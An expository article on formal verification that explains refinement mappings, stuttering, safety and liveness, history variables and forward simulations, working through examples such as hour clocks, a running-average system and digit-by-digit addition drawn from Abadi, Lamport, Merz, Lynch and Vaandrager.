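# Forward and Backward Simulations, Refinement Mappings and Prophecy Variables

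## What it means for one system to implement another

Forward simulations, backward simulations, refinement mappings and prophecy variables are techniques from formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that programs, protocols and circuits work correctly. They all relate two descriptions of a system: a detailed one, close to what a machine will run, and a simpler one that specifies what users can rely on. The goal is to prove that the simpler system could also do anything an outsider can see the detailed system do. We call the detailed system concrete, or C, and the simpler one abstract, or A.

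A direct proof would compare complete histories of the two systems, and there are usually infinitely many of these. The techniques compare individual states instead. A refinement mapping is a function that assigns a state of A to each state of C. Forward and backward simulations are relations, so they may link one state of C to several states of A. A prophecy variable is an extra variable that the prover adds to C to predict what C will do later, for cases in which a choice occurs earlier in A than in C. Proofs of this kind have been applied to working software, and *where simulation came from* (2025), a short history of the idea, gives the seL4 operating-system kernel as an example.

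### States, steps and behaviours

The usual model of a system is a state machine. It has a set of states, some of them initial, and a next-state relation, which is the set of pairs (s, t) such that the machine can move from s to t in one step. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) writes the machine as a triple (Σ, F, N), where Σ is the set of states, which may be infinite, F is the set of initial states, and N is the next-state relation. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in F and in which each successive pair either belongs to N or repeats the same state.

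A machine is nondeterministic if it has several initial states, or if some state has more than one possible successor. In an abstract system, nondeterminism usually represents a decision left to the implementer.

An observer sees only part of each state, so Abadi and Lamport split a state into an external part e and an internal part y, which serves only to describe how the system works. One of their examples is a queue. The natural way to specify a queue is to keep a list of waiting elements, add to one end and remove from the other. The list is internal because a user sees only elements going in and coming out. A concrete queue may use an array instead, and the difference should not matter to the user.

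A sequence of external states e₀, e₁, e₂, … is a visible behaviour of A if there are internal states y₀, y₁, y₂, … such that (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), (e₂, y₂), … is a complete behaviour of A. C implements, or refines, A if every visible behaviour of C is also a visible behaviour of A. C may have fewer visible behaviours than A because its designer has settled questions that A leaves open. The definition assumes that both systems describe external states in the same terms, which may not hold when one uses integers and the other uses strings of bits.

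### Two clocks, and why steps may change nothing

Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, tries the definition out on a digital clock with tape over its minute display. What remains is an hour clock. Its one variable, hr, starts anywhere from 1 to 12, and the obvious rule for a step is

hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1,

where the prime marks the value after the step. Now take the tape off. The hour-minute clock has a second variable, min, which goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after 59; hr changes only on the step that takes min from 59 to 0.

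Peeling off a piece of tape does not change the hour display, so the hour-minute clock should implement the hour clock. Under these rules it does not, because the hour clock's rule requires hr to change at every step, whereas the hour-minute clock takes 59 steps in a row that leave hr unchanged. The hour clock's specification is at fault, and its rule should be weakened to "hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1, or hr′ = hr". The hour-minute clock's rule should likewise allow steps that change neither the hour nor the minute, so that a clock that also shows seconds can implement it. With both rules amended, the hour-minute clock implements the hour clock.

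A step that leaves all the variables of a specification unchanged is a stuttering step of that specification. A tick from 7:14 to 7:15 is a stuttering step for the hour clock but not for the hour-minute clock. Abadi and Lamport admit only specifications that are invariant under stuttering, which means that if a specification permits a behaviour, it also permits every behaviour that results from repeating states or deleting repeats. Someone who watches only the hours could not tell these behaviours apart.

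Lamport uses two analogies to show why allowing stuttering steps is natural. In the web note *Stuttering Steps*, a specification describes the set of valid videos of a system. A higher frame rate records the same state on more frames, but the result is still a valid video of the same system. The textbook *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) compares the specification of a clock with an astronomer's description of a planet. The description stays true when a small, fast spacecraft orbits the same star, and the planet should not need new equations because of it. Likewise, a behaviour is a history of a whole universe that includes the clock, and other things may happen between the clock's ticks.

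A processor designer, for example, wants to show that a circuit design implements the instruction set, which is the programmer's view of the machine. While the circuit loads its pipeline, the series of stages through which instructions pass, nothing changes that a programmer could see. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) therefore defines refinement so that the circuit can stutter, meaning that it can take steps with no visible effect.

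Stuttering also removes the need to treat finite behaviours as a special case, because the behaviour of a system that halts continues with stuttering steps forever. The drawback is that the amended hour clock may stop at any moment and still satisfy its specification.

### Safety and liveness

Ruling out the stopped clock requires a liveness property, which asserts that something good eventually happens. A safety property asserts only that something bad never happens. Abadi and Lamport's example of a safety property for the queue is that the sequence of elements removed is always an initial part of the sequence of elements added, so the queue never reorders or duplicates elements, or returns one that was not added. A liveness property for the queue is that an attempt to add an element eventually finishes if the queue is not full, as does an attempt to remove one if the queue is not empty.

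The exact definitions turn on finite prefixes. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider first made them precise, and Lamport's textbook gives a version suited to stuttering. Treat a finite sequence of states as satisfying a property if it does so once its last state repeats forever. Then:

- A property is a safety property if a behaviour satisfies it exactly when every nonempty finite prefix of the behaviour satisfies it.
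- A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states is a prefix of some behaviour that satisfies it.

A queue that delivers an element out of order goes wrong at an identifiable step, but no such step can be identified when an attempt to add an element is still unfinished after a million steps, because it may finish on the next one.

A state machine alone can impose only safety requirements on complete behaviours, because it may always stutter. For example, a queue that stays in its initial state forever violates no safety requirement. Abadi and Lamport therefore add a supplementary property to each state machine, normally to express liveness requirements. The specification's behaviours are those that satisfy both the state machine and this property. For the clock, the supplementary property is that it advances forever.

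### States or actions

Some authors record what a system does, not what its display shows. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, describe a system as an automaton with a set of states, a nonempty set of start states, a set of actions, and a set of steps (s′, a, s), each of which leads from state s′ to state s by way of action a. One special action, τ, is internal. All the others are external. An execution alternates states and actions, beginning from a start state, and it may be finite or infinite. Its trace is what remains after one strikes out the states and every τ. A drinks machine in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) has among its traces the empty one, "insert coin", and "insert coin, select drink". In this setting C implements A if every trace of C is a trace of A. (Lynch and Vaandrager's own letters are A for the implementation and B for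 the specification, so anyone who turns to their paper has to translate.)

The two styles correspond closely. Lamport and Merz (2020) explain in *Prophecy Made Simple* that an event corresponds to a step that satisfies some condition on the states before and after it, and a transition that produces no event (a τ step) corresponds to a stuttering step. A τ step may change the internal state, as when a queue moves an element from one slot of its array to another, but an outside observer sees no change. Deleting τ from a trace therefore serves the same purpose as ignoring repeats in a sequence of external states.

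One difference is that the automaton has no supplementary property. Its steps alone determine its traces, so imposing liveness requires adding something to the model.

### Finite traces and infinite ones

Showing that every finite trace of C is a trace of A is not enough to show that C implements A, even though any observation of a system is finite. C may also have an infinite trace that A lacks, as in a small example from Lynch and Vaandrager. The states of both systems are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. C starts at 0 and moves up by one at each step, performing the action *a* every time. A may start at any number and moves down by one at each step, also performing *a*, until it reaches 0 and stops. A can match any finite run of C by starting at a high enough number, but it always stops eventually, so it cannot match C's infinite run.

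Here, an unbounded hidden choice adds a liveness requirement, termination, to a machine that seemed to express only safety. Abadi and Lamport construct a similar case with states. The visible part counts 0, 1, 2, … while a hidden counter, set to an arbitrary number on the first step, runs down to zero and stops the count. The visible part can therefore count for any finite number of steps, but not forever.

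Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if A has finite invisible nondeterminism, inclusion of finite traces implies inclusion of all traces. For automata, this condition means that A has finitely many start states and that, from any state, any finite sequence of external actions can lead to only finitely many states. Each finite prefix of an infinite trace of C is a trace of A, so after each prefix A could be in at least one state, and by assumption in only finitely many. These states form an infinite graph, with an arrow from each state possible after n actions to each state that A can reach from it by the next action. The graph has finitely many starting points and finitely many arrows out of each point, so by Kőnig's lemma it contains an infinite path. That path is an execution of A with the required trace. The condition applies only to A; C may have any amount of nondeterminism. The countdown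 machine does not meet the condition because it has infinitely many start states.

### What an argument about single steps gains

Suppose C has the behaviour (e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), (e₂, z₂), …, where the z's are C's internal states. To prove that C implements A, one has to find internal states y₀, y₁, y₂, … that make (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), (e₂, y₂), … a behaviour of A, and do this for every behaviour of C. The direct proof is hard because the right choice of y₃ may depend on the entire sequence, including what C does a thousand steps later.

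The proof is easier if each y depends only on C's state at the same moment, so that some function f gives (eᵢ, yᵢ) = f(eᵢ, zᵢ). It is easier still if f maps every step of C to a step of A or to a stuttering step. To prove safety, the prover then checks that f maps initial states to initial states and checks each kind of step once. By induction, f maps every behaviour of C to one that A's state machine permits. If f also meets a further condition for liveness, it is a refinement mapping. For the queue, f would map the array to the list of elements it represents.

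The hour-minute clock has 720 states and 720 steps that change the state. Let f be the function that drops the minutes. Of those steps, 708 leave hr unchanged, which the hour clock permits as stuttering, and 12 advance it by one hour, which the hour clock permits as a real step. Checking these 720 steps covers infinitely many behaviours, since the clock may stutter for any length of time at any point.

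Step-by-step checks alone do not establish liveness. *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) makes this point for Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run only if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Standard simulation ignores which states are accepting, so matching every step of one automaton with a step of another does not prove that the first accepts only what the second does. A second limitation is that C may implement A even though no suitable function f exists. Simulation relations address this problem, as do auxiliary variables, which a prover adds to C without changing its visible behaviour.

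### Origins

The idea predates most of the terms now used for it. In a handwritten memo of 1970, reproduced in *where simulation came from*, Robin Milner observed that programmers often store data in an "unnatural" form for efficiency but still think in terms of the natural one. He wanted to show how the real program simulates an ideal program that nobody wrote. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) presented the theory and a proof technique. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) cited Milner's work and gave a method that uses an invariant, a statement that stays true after every operation, and an abstraction function from each concrete value to the abstract value it represents. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) took the word "simulation" from Milner and David Park, replaced the function with a relation, and gave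 two rules for data types, a third way of describing a system. By then, as Lamport recalls in a note on his paper with Abadi, refinement mappings were already standard for concurrent systems, and people knew that the concrete system sometimes needed extra variables to record its past. Jim Saxe found a simple example that such variables could not handle. Lamport devised prophecy variables in response, and his 1988 paper with Abadi gave conditions under which the two kinds of variable together always suffice. In 1995, Lynch and Vaandrager put the various notions into one framework and worked out how they relate.

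## Mapping each concrete state to one abstract state

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a guide for users of Lamport's specification language, describe a refinement mapping as the standard way to show that a specification implies a more abstract one. Abadi and Lamport require such a mapping f to meet four conditions:

- **R1.** For every state s of C, f(s) has the same external part as s.
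- **R2.** If s is an initial state of C, then f(s) is an initial state of A.
- **R3.** If C can step from s to t, then either A can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
- **R4.** If s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a behaviour of C, then f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), … satisfies A's supplementary property.

The first three conditions are local, so a prover can check them by looking at single states or pairs of states. R4 is not local because it concerns whole behaviours. When proving R4, the prover can assume that C meets its own liveness requirements, since a behaviour of C satisfies C's supplementary property by definition.

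These conditions imply that every visible behaviour of C is a visible behaviour of A. For any behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of C, the induction from the previous section uses R2 and R3 to show that A's state machine permits the sequence f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), …. By R4, this sequence also satisfies A's supplementary property, so it is a complete behaviour of A. By R1, it has the same external states as the original behaviour.

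### A running average

Lamport and Merz illustrate the method with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers so far. Its external variables are *in* and *out*. *In* holds the latest integer until the system responds to it, and otherwise holds rdy, a special value that is not a number. *Out* holds the latest average. At the start, *in* = rdy and *out* = 0.

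The abstract system A has two internal variables, *num* and *sum*, both initially 0. They hold the number of integers that it has processed and their total. It can take two kinds of step:

- An input step is possible when *in* = rdy. It sets *in* to any integer and leaves the other variables alone.
- An output step is possible when *in* ≠ rdy. It sets sum′ = sum + in, num′ = num + 1, out′ = sum′/num′ and in′ = rdy.

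The concrete system C has one internal variable, *seq*, which holds the entire sequence of inputs and starts empty (⟨ ⟩). Its input step also appends the new integer to *seq*. Its output step sets out′ = Sum(seq)/Len(seq), the average of the inputs, leaves *seq* unchanged and sets *in* back to rdy.

C is called "concrete" only because it is the system whose correctness we want to prove. In this example, C stores more than A and isn't closer to an efficient program.

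R1 fixes what f does to *in* and *out*, so the prover has to find values only for *num* and *sum*. The obvious guess is Len(seq) and Sum(seq). It is right after each output but wrong while an input is pending, because C appends an integer when it arrives, whereas A adds it to the total only when it produces the output. With the obvious guess, C's first input step would map to a step that changes *in* from rdy to 3 and *num* from 0 to 1 at once, and A has no such step. The mapping must leave out the last element while an input is pending. Writing Front(seq) for the sequence without its last element, with Front(⟨ ⟩) = ⟨ ⟩, Lamport and Merz define:

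num ← Len(seq) if in = rdy, and Len(Front(seq)) otherwise

sum ← Sum(seq) if in = rdy, and Sum(Front(seq)) otherwise

For the inputs 3 and −2, the states of C and the values that f assigns to A's internal variables are as follows.

| State | in | out | seq in C | num in A | sum in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rdy | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 is pending | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| After the first output | rdy | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
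| −2 is pending | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| After the second output | rdy | 1/2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

The table without its *seq* column is a behaviour of A. When −2 arrives, *seq* grows but the mapped count and total stay at 1 and 3, as A's input step requires. On the output step, *seq* stays the same but *in* returns to rdy, so the mapping now includes the last element. The count rises to 2, the total becomes 3 + (−2) = 1, and the output is 1/2.

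A proof must cover all inputs. R2 holds because the empty sequence has length 0 and total 0. For R3, an input step appends an integer to *seq*, and Front of the extended sequence is the old *seq*, so the mapped *num* and *sum* do not change. An output step changes the mapped values from Len(Front(seq)) and Sum(Front(seq)) to Len(seq) and Sum(seq). A requires the count to grow by 1 and the total by *in*, which seems to follow because *seq* has one more element than Front(seq), and that element is the pending input.

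### Unreachable states and invariants

The last sentence relies on a fact that is not in C's step rules. In the state where *in* = 7, *out* = 0 and *seq* = ⟨3⟩, the mapping gives *num* = 0 and *sum* = 0. C's output step sets *out* to 3, and the mapped total becomes 3, but A's output step from the mapped state would have to add 7 and output 7, so R3 fails.

C can never reach this state, because the input step that sets *in* to 7 also appends 7 to *seq*. Lamport and Merz make the same point with *seq* = ⟨rdy⟩, a sequence whose sum is undefined. Only the reachable states, those that occur in behaviours of C, matter for implementation. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds in every reachable state and excludes the troublesome states.

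The invariant in Lamport and Merz's 2020 text has a clause that says *out* is an integer. Their own example refutes it, since the second output is 1/2, and the version that Lamport and Merz published in a journal in 2022 keeps the mistake. Replacing "integer" with "rational number" repairs it. The corrected invariant, Inv, says that:

1. *in* is an integer or rdy;
2. *out* is a rational number;
3. *seq* is a finite sequence of integers;
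4. if *in* ≠ rdy, then *seq* is not empty and its last element is *in*.

The proof that Inv is an invariant is by induction. Inv holds initially because *in* is rdy, *out* is 0 and *seq* is empty, and the fourth clause applies only when *in* ≠ rdy. Each kind of step also preserves Inv. An input step sets *in* to an integer and appends that integer to *seq*, which establishes the first, third and fourth clauses, and it leaves *out* unchanged. An output step sets *in* to rdy, so the fourth clause no longer applies. Because the fourth clause held before the step, *seq* was not empty, so the new *out* is an integer divided by a positive integer. A stuttering step changes none of these variables.

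The clauses have to be proved together. "*out* is a rational number" is true in every reachable state, but it would fail the second task on its own, because the output step would divide by zero if an input were pending while *seq* was empty. A prover may therefore have to strengthen a true statement before the induction goes through.

With Inv, the check of the output step succeeds. The fourth clause gives Len(seq) = Len(Front(seq)) + 1 and Sum(seq) = Sum(Front(seq)) + in, which are the changes A requires. In general, the prover may assume that the invariant holds both before and after the step when checking R3. Abadi and Lamport restrict C's set of states to those that satisfy whatever invariant the proof needs, instead of using explicit invariants. Both approaches take the same work, because the prover still has to show that C's steps never leave the restricted set.

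### Many concrete steps for one abstract step

In the averaging example, each step of C matches one step of A. Lamport gives an example in which a whole computation matches a single step. The abstract program has variables x, y, z and *end*. In one step it sets z to x + y and *end* to true, and then it stops. The concrete program adds two numbers digit by digit. It stores each number as a sequence of digits with the lowest digit first, so ⟨8, 5⟩ stands for 58. Each step removes the first digit from each of the sequences u and v, adds both digits to the carry, appends the last digit of the result to a sequence *sum*, and updates the carry.

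Lamport treats the mapping as a substitution. The prover replaces each variable of A with an expression in the variables of C and shows that C's formula implies the resulting formula. The substitution can translate every variable of A, so it also covers systems that represent the same data differently, as when one uses numbers and the other uses sequences of digits.

One of C's steps has to match A's addition, and it must be the first. After that step C has already discarded the lowest digits, so its state no longer determines the original values of x and y. Lamport therefore maps *end* to the statement "*sum* is not empty", which becomes true on the first step. From then on z has to equal the final answer, although C has computed only one digit of it. Writing Val for the number that a sequence of digits represents, he maps z to

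Val(sum) + 10^Len(sum) × (carry + Val(u) + Val(v)).

For 58 + 67, this value starts at 0 + 1 × (0 + 58 + 67) = 125. After one step, *sum* is ⟨5⟩, the carry is 1, and 5 and 6 remain, giving 5 + 10 × (1 + 5 + 6) = 125. After two steps it is 25 + 100 × 1 = 125, and after three *sum* is ⟨5, 2, 1⟩, which represents 125. The value never changes because each step only moves a digit from the bracket into *sum*. Lamport maps x and y to 0 once *sum* is not empty, so they also stop changing after the first step. All later steps therefore map to stuttering steps.

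A mapping can thus supply a result that C has not yet produced, as long as C's current state determines it.

### Liveness under a mapping

Conditions R1 to R3 establish only safety, which can be a weak guarantee. Like the queue that never leaves its initial state, a system C with no steps satisfies any safety specification that allows its initial state, because R3 then holds vacuously. An averaging system that accepts an integer and never responds also satisfies all three conditions. R4 can exclude such systems.

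Liveness requirements are usually fairness conditions on actions. An action is a kind of step, such as input or output, and it is enabled in a state if the system can take a step of that kind from there. Weak fairness to an action means that if the action stays enabled forever from some point on, a step of that kind eventually occurs. Lamport and Merz give an example much like the running average. A server reports whether each input is the largest or smallest so far, and they impose weak fairness on its response so that every input produces an output.

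If we add the same fairness requirement to the output actions of both averaging systems, R4 requires us to prove that the mapped behaviour is fair to A's output action. That action is enabled exactly when *in* ≠ rdy, and so is C's. While an input is pending, C can only stutter or produce the output. Fairness prevents C from stuttering forever, so it eventually produces the output, and that step maps to an output step of A.

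When C takes several steps before it responds, the argument must also show that those steps end. Suppose C computes each average by scanning the stored sequence. The input step sets a counter i to the new length of *seq* and a running total to 0. While i is above 0, a scan step adds the i-th element to the total and lowers i by 1. C can output the total divided by Len(seq) only when i = 0. For ⟨3, −2⟩, the counter goes 2, 1, 0 and the total goes 0, −2, 1, after which C outputs 1/2. The scan steps do not change *in*, *out* or *seq*, so under the same mapping they are stuttering steps of A. But R1 to R3 would still hold if a faulty scan looped forever.

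A well-founded measure rules this out. Such a measure takes values in an ordered set with no infinite descending sequence, such as the natural numbers, and here the measure is i. Assume that C is weakly fair to both its scan and its output action, and suppose that an input stays pending forever. No new input can arrive, so i never rises. While i is above 0, a scan step is enabled, so by fairness one eventually occurs and lowers i. A natural number cannot fall forever, so i reaches 0 and stays there. The output action is then enabled forever, so by fairness an output step occurs, which contradicts the assumption that the input stays pending. The argument needs no upper limit on the length of the sequence. Abadi and Lamport are referring to such methods when they point out that local reasoning can help to prove R4 even though R4 itself is not local.

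Lamport gives a general pattern for these proofs. For each action *a* to which A is fair, the prover looks for an action *b* of C, and for statements Q and P about C's states, such that:

- Q holds whenever *a* is enabled in the mapped state;
- if Q holds forever, then from some point on P holds forever;
- P guarantees that *b* is enabled, and C is weakly fair to *b*;
- a *b* step taken when P holds maps to an *a* step.

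If *a* stays enabled forever, these conditions guarantee that a *b* step occurs, and hence an *a* step. In the scanning example, Q is "an input is pending", P is "an input is pending and i = 0", and *b* is C's output action. The measure proves the second condition. The others can be proved by checking only states and steps, with the help of invariants.

The prover must first work out when *a* is enabled in A and then translate the answer into C's variables. Substituting C's variables into the action first can give a different result. Suppose A has a counter n and an action that sets n′ = n + 1, and the mapping sends n to the constant 0. The action is always enabled in A, so fairness requires it to keep happening, and the mapped behaviour violates fairness because n stays at 0. Substituting first turns the action into 0 = 0 + 1, which no step can satisfy, so the action would seem never to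 be enabled and the fairness condition would seem to hold. Lamport shows that substituting first gives the right answer for most actions that arise in practice, but not for all.

Even a complete proof of R4 may show little about the program, depending on what the mapping means. In the digit-by-digit example, *end* becomes true after the first digit, so a program that added one pair of digits and then stopped would still implement the abstract program under that mapping, including a requirement that *end* eventually become true. Lamport warns of a similar problem with an algorithm that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. If every state of the algorithm is mapped to an abstract state in which both processes are idle and the resource is free, the proof succeeds but shows nothing about the algorithm. The abstract fairness conditions do not expose the problem, because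 they allow a process to stay idle forever. R1 prevents such mappings for external variables, since f must leave them unchanged, but in both examples the mapping translates every variable.

For specifications in which the environment need never make a request, Lamport suggests adding fairness to the requests in both systems and checking whether the proof still works. For example, the averaging system that does nothing satisfies R4 when fairness applies only to outputs, because no input is ever pending. It fails once A must also be fair to inputs, because A's input action stays enabled forever and never occurs.

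### When no function exists

Abadi and Lamport identify three reasons why there may be no refinement mapping even when C implements A.

- **A remembers more.** A's internal state contains information about the past that C has discarded, as happens if the two averaging systems swap roles and f has to recover ⟨3, −2⟩ from a count of 2 and a total of 1, and the remedy is a history variable, which makes C record the past.
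- **A chooses earlier.** A makes a nondeterministic choice that C's state does not yet determine, as when A picks ten arbitrary values before displaying any of them and C picks each one as it displays it, and the remedy is a prophecy variable.
- **A takes more steps.** A function turns one step of C into at most one step of A, so it cannot relate a clock that advances ten seconds at a time to one that must count each second internally, and the remedy is a stuttering variable, which gives C extra steps that change nothing else.

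## When the abstract system remembers more: history variables and forward simulation

A specification is often easiest to read when it records the whole past, but an implementation usually keeps only what it needs to continue. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this mismatch with a clock. The abstract clock A has an unbounded internal count k, which starts at 0 and increases by one at each step. In the simplest version, A displays only the lowest binary digit of k. The concrete clock C has no internal state, and its display alternates between 0 and 1, starting at 0. Both clocks display the same sequence, so C implements A.

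No refinement mapping can prove this. C has only two states, so a mapping would have to assign one count, m, to the display 0 and one count, n, to the display 1. C steps from 0 to 1, and A has a matching step only if n = m + 1. C also steps from 1 back to 0, which requires m = n + 1. Together these give m = m + 2, which is impossible. A cannot stutter at either step, because the display changes at both. Limiting the count does not help either. In the longer version of their paper, Abadi and Lamport use a three-bit clock, which returns to 0 after 7. The equation then has to hold only modulo 8, but it is still false.

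The prover can either add the missing count to C or replace the function with a relation.

### Adding a record of the past

Suppose we add to C an internal variable h that starts at 0 and increases by one whenever the display changes. With states written as (display, h), the extended clock passes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and so on. The display is always the lowest bit of h, so the function that sets k to h is a refinement mapping to A.

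This h is a history variable. The mapping shows only that the extended clock implements A. To conclude anything about C, the prover also needs to know that adding h left the visible behaviours unchanged. Abadi and Lamport give five conditions that guarantee this. If Cʰ is the extended system, they are:

- **H1.** Every state of Cʰ is a pair (s, h), where s is a state of C and h is an extra internal component.
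- **H2.** Dropping h from the initial states of Cʰ gives exactly the initial states of C.
- **H3.** If Cʰ can step from (s, h) to (t, h′), then either C can step from s to t, or s = t.
- **H4.** If C can step from s to t, and (s, h) is a state of Cʰ, then there is a value h′ such that Cʰ can step from (s, h) to (t, h′).
- **H5.** A sequence of states satisfies the supplementary property of Cʰ exactly when the same sequence without h satisfies that of C.

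The first half of the proof shows that Cʰ allows no external behaviour that C does not. Dropping h from every state of any behaviour of Cʰ gives a sequence that starts in an initial state of C by H2, takes only steps of C or stuttering steps by H3, and satisfies C's supplementary property by H5. This sequence is therefore a behaviour of C, and by H1 it has the same external part as the original behaviour.

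To show that every behaviour of C extends to a behaviour of Cʰ, take any behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of C. By H2, there is an h₀ such that (s₀, h₀) is an initial state of Cʰ. By H4, there is an h₁ such that Cʰ can step from (s₀, h₀) to (s₁, h₁), and repeating this step gives h₂, h₃ and so on. Where C stutters, h keeps its value. By H5, the resulting sequence satisfies the supplementary property, so it is a behaviour of Cʰ.

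Each condition excludes a particular mistake. H1 requires h to be internal, so an observer cannot read the count. Without H2, the two-state clock could start at 1. H3 prevents a counter from giving the system new moves, such as making an hour clock skip from 3 to 5 on its hundredth tick. H4 prevents the counter from blocking old moves, as it would if it had no value after 99 and the display froze there. H5 forbids requiring h to eventually stop growing, because that requirement would rule out a clock that runs forever.

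In practice, the prover can meet these conditions by defining h according to the rule Lamport and Merz give. One expression sets the initial value of h. For each kind of step, another expression sets h′ from the old value of h and the old and new values of C's variables. The original conditions on C's steps stay in place, so adding h cannot create new steps. It also cannot block a step, because the expression always supplies a value for h′. The prover can use the rule without proving anything about the system's behaviour.

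Fairness conditions also carry over to Cʰ. Suppose C is weakly fair to its response action, and let the extended response be the same action with the update to h included. The two actions are enabled in the same states of Cʰ, and every step of Cʰ that performs one performs the other, so fairness to one is equivalent to fairness to the other in Cʰ.

The idea is older than refinement mappings for concurrent systems. Lynch and Vaandrager trace it to a 1968 report by Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory. Owicki and Gries later verified parallel programs using such variables, which they allowed only in assignments to auxiliary variables. This restriction depends on the text of a program in a particular language, whereas H1 to H5 refer only to states and steps.

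### Averages without the list of inputs

The two averaging systems from the previous section can swap roles. C keeps only the count *num* and the total *sum*, and A keeps the whole sequence *seq*. After the inputs 3 and −2, C has *num* = 2, *sum* = 1 and *out* = 1/2. It reaches the same state after the inputs 0 and 1. But A must have *seq* = ⟨3, −2⟩ in the first case and ⟨0, 1⟩ in the second, so no function of C's state can determine *seq*.

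Lamport and Merz add a history variable h that starts as the empty sequence. Each input step appends the new integer to h, each output step leaves h unchanged, and the refinement mapping sets *seq* to h. The only check that takes some work is the output step. C sets *out* to (sum + in)/(num + 1), while A requires Sum(h)/Len(h). The two agree because of the following invariant:

- when *in* = rdy, num = Len(h) and sum = Sum(h);
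- when an input is pending, *in* is the last element of h, num = Len(Front(h)) and sum = Sum(Front(h)).

These formulas also defined the refinement mapping in the opposite direction, where they supplied the values of *num* and *sum*. Here they relate C's own variables to the added record.

In a version in Lamport's textbook, C stores even less, keeping only the count and the average on display. When a number arrives, C multiplies the two to recover the old total, so the new average is (avg × num + in)/(num + 1). In this version, A adds a number to its sequence on the output step, not on the input step. A history variable must match A's record at every moment, so here it must also be updated on the output step.

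The server that reports whether each input is the largest or smallest so far works the same way. C keeps the smallest and largest inputs, A keeps the set of all inputs, and h collects that set. Lamport and Merz acknowledge the objection that perhaps a good specification should not store information its implementation does not need. They answer that the extra information sometimes makes the specification simpler. The actual hardware or software does not have to store h, which exists only in the proof.

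### Linking one state to many

We can also prove that C implements A without changing C, by using a relation that links display 0 to every even count k and display 1 to every odd k. C's initial display, 0, is linked to A's initial count, 0. When C steps from 0 to 1, A can step from any even k to k + 1, which is odd and therefore linked to 1. The step from 1 to 0 works the same way. The relation avoids the earlier contradiction, which arose because a function has to map display 0 to a single even number.

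This relation is a forward simulation. Lynch and Vaandrager define the notion for automata, whose steps carry actions. A forward simulation from C to A is a relation between their states such that:

- **F1.** Every start state of C has a link to at least one start state of A.
- **F2.** If C can step from s to t by an action a, and s has a link to u, then t has a link to some state v that A can reach from u with the same visible effect.

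If a is external, "the same visible effect" means that A performs a once, with any number of internal τ steps before and after it. If a is τ, A may take any number of τ steps, including none. One step of C can therefore match several steps of A, which condition R3 for refinement mappings does not allow.

F2 has to hold for every state u linked to s, but it requires only one suitable v. The proof that a forward simulation implies trace inclusion shows why. Let s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, … be an execution of C. By F1, A has a start state u₀ linked to s₀. Now suppose that A has reached a state uᵢ linked to sᵢ, with the same trace as C so far. The earlier steps have fixed uᵢ, so F2 must hold for whichever linked state that is. F2 then gives a state uᵢ₊₁ linked to sᵢ₊₁, and a way for A to reach it that adds the same external action to the trace, or none if C's action was τ. By induction, A can match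 every finite execution of C.

Infinite executions need no separate argument. Each stage of the construction extends the previous one and never revises it, so the stages join into a single execution of A with the whole trace. (If C eventually performs only τ steps, A's execution may be finite, but its trace is still the same.)

Therefore, no forward simulation can relate the two counting systems from the first section, where C runs forever and A counts down to 0. If C's start state were linked to A's start state n, A would reach 0 after n steps and could not match C's next step.

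For the averaging systems, the relation links each state of C to all the sequences that the invariant permits. When no input is pending and *num* = 2 and *sum* = 1, these are all the pairs of integers whose sum is 1, such as ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩. If C then receives 5, A appends 5 to whichever sequence it has. On the output step, A averages three numbers whose total is 6 and displays 2, as C does. This holds for every such pair, so the relation doesn't have to determine which one came before the 5.

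### Why the two methods have the same power

The history variable and the forward simulation are two forms of the same proof. Lynch and Vaandrager prove this in a theorem about automata, which they describe as a precise version of a folklore result. They define a refinement mapping as a function that sends start states to start states and each step to a series of steps with the same visible effect. A history relation is a forward simulation whose inverse is a refinement mapping. It formalises the addition of a history variable h by relating each state s to the extended states (s, h), and its inverse drops h.

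A forward simulation from C to A exists if and only if there is a system M with a history relation from C to M and a refinement mapping from M to A.

Suppose first that R is a forward simulation from C to A. The states of M are the pairs (s, u) that R links. A pair is a start state if s and u are both start states. M can step from (s, u) to (t, v) by the action a if C can step from s to t by a, and A can get from u to v with the same visible effect. Three checks complete this half of the proof:

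1. The relation that links each s to all pairs (s, u) is a forward simulation from C to M. If s is a start state, F1 for R supplies a start state u, so (s, u) is a start state of M. If C steps from s to t and M is in the state (s, u), then F2 for R supplies a v such that M can step to (t, v).
2. The inverse of this relation, which sends (s, u) to s, is a refinement mapping, because every step of M contains a step of C. The relation is therefore a history relation.
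3. The function that sends (s, u) to u is a refinement mapping from M to A, because every step of M also contains a matching series of steps of A.

For the clock, M starts at (0, 0) and steps through (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and so on. These are the states of C with the counter h. The construction thus recovers the history variable from the parity relation, and the variable's value is a state of A that could correspond to the current state of C.

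For the other half, suppose that M exists. The history relation is a forward simulation from C to M, and the refinement mapping is a forward simulation from M to A that links each state of M to a single state of A. We combine them by linking a state s of C to a state u of A if the history relation links s to some state of M that the refinement mapping sends to u. F1 is immediate. For F2, M may match one step of C with several steps of its own. The refinement mapping takes each of these to steps of A, which join end to end to match the original step of C.

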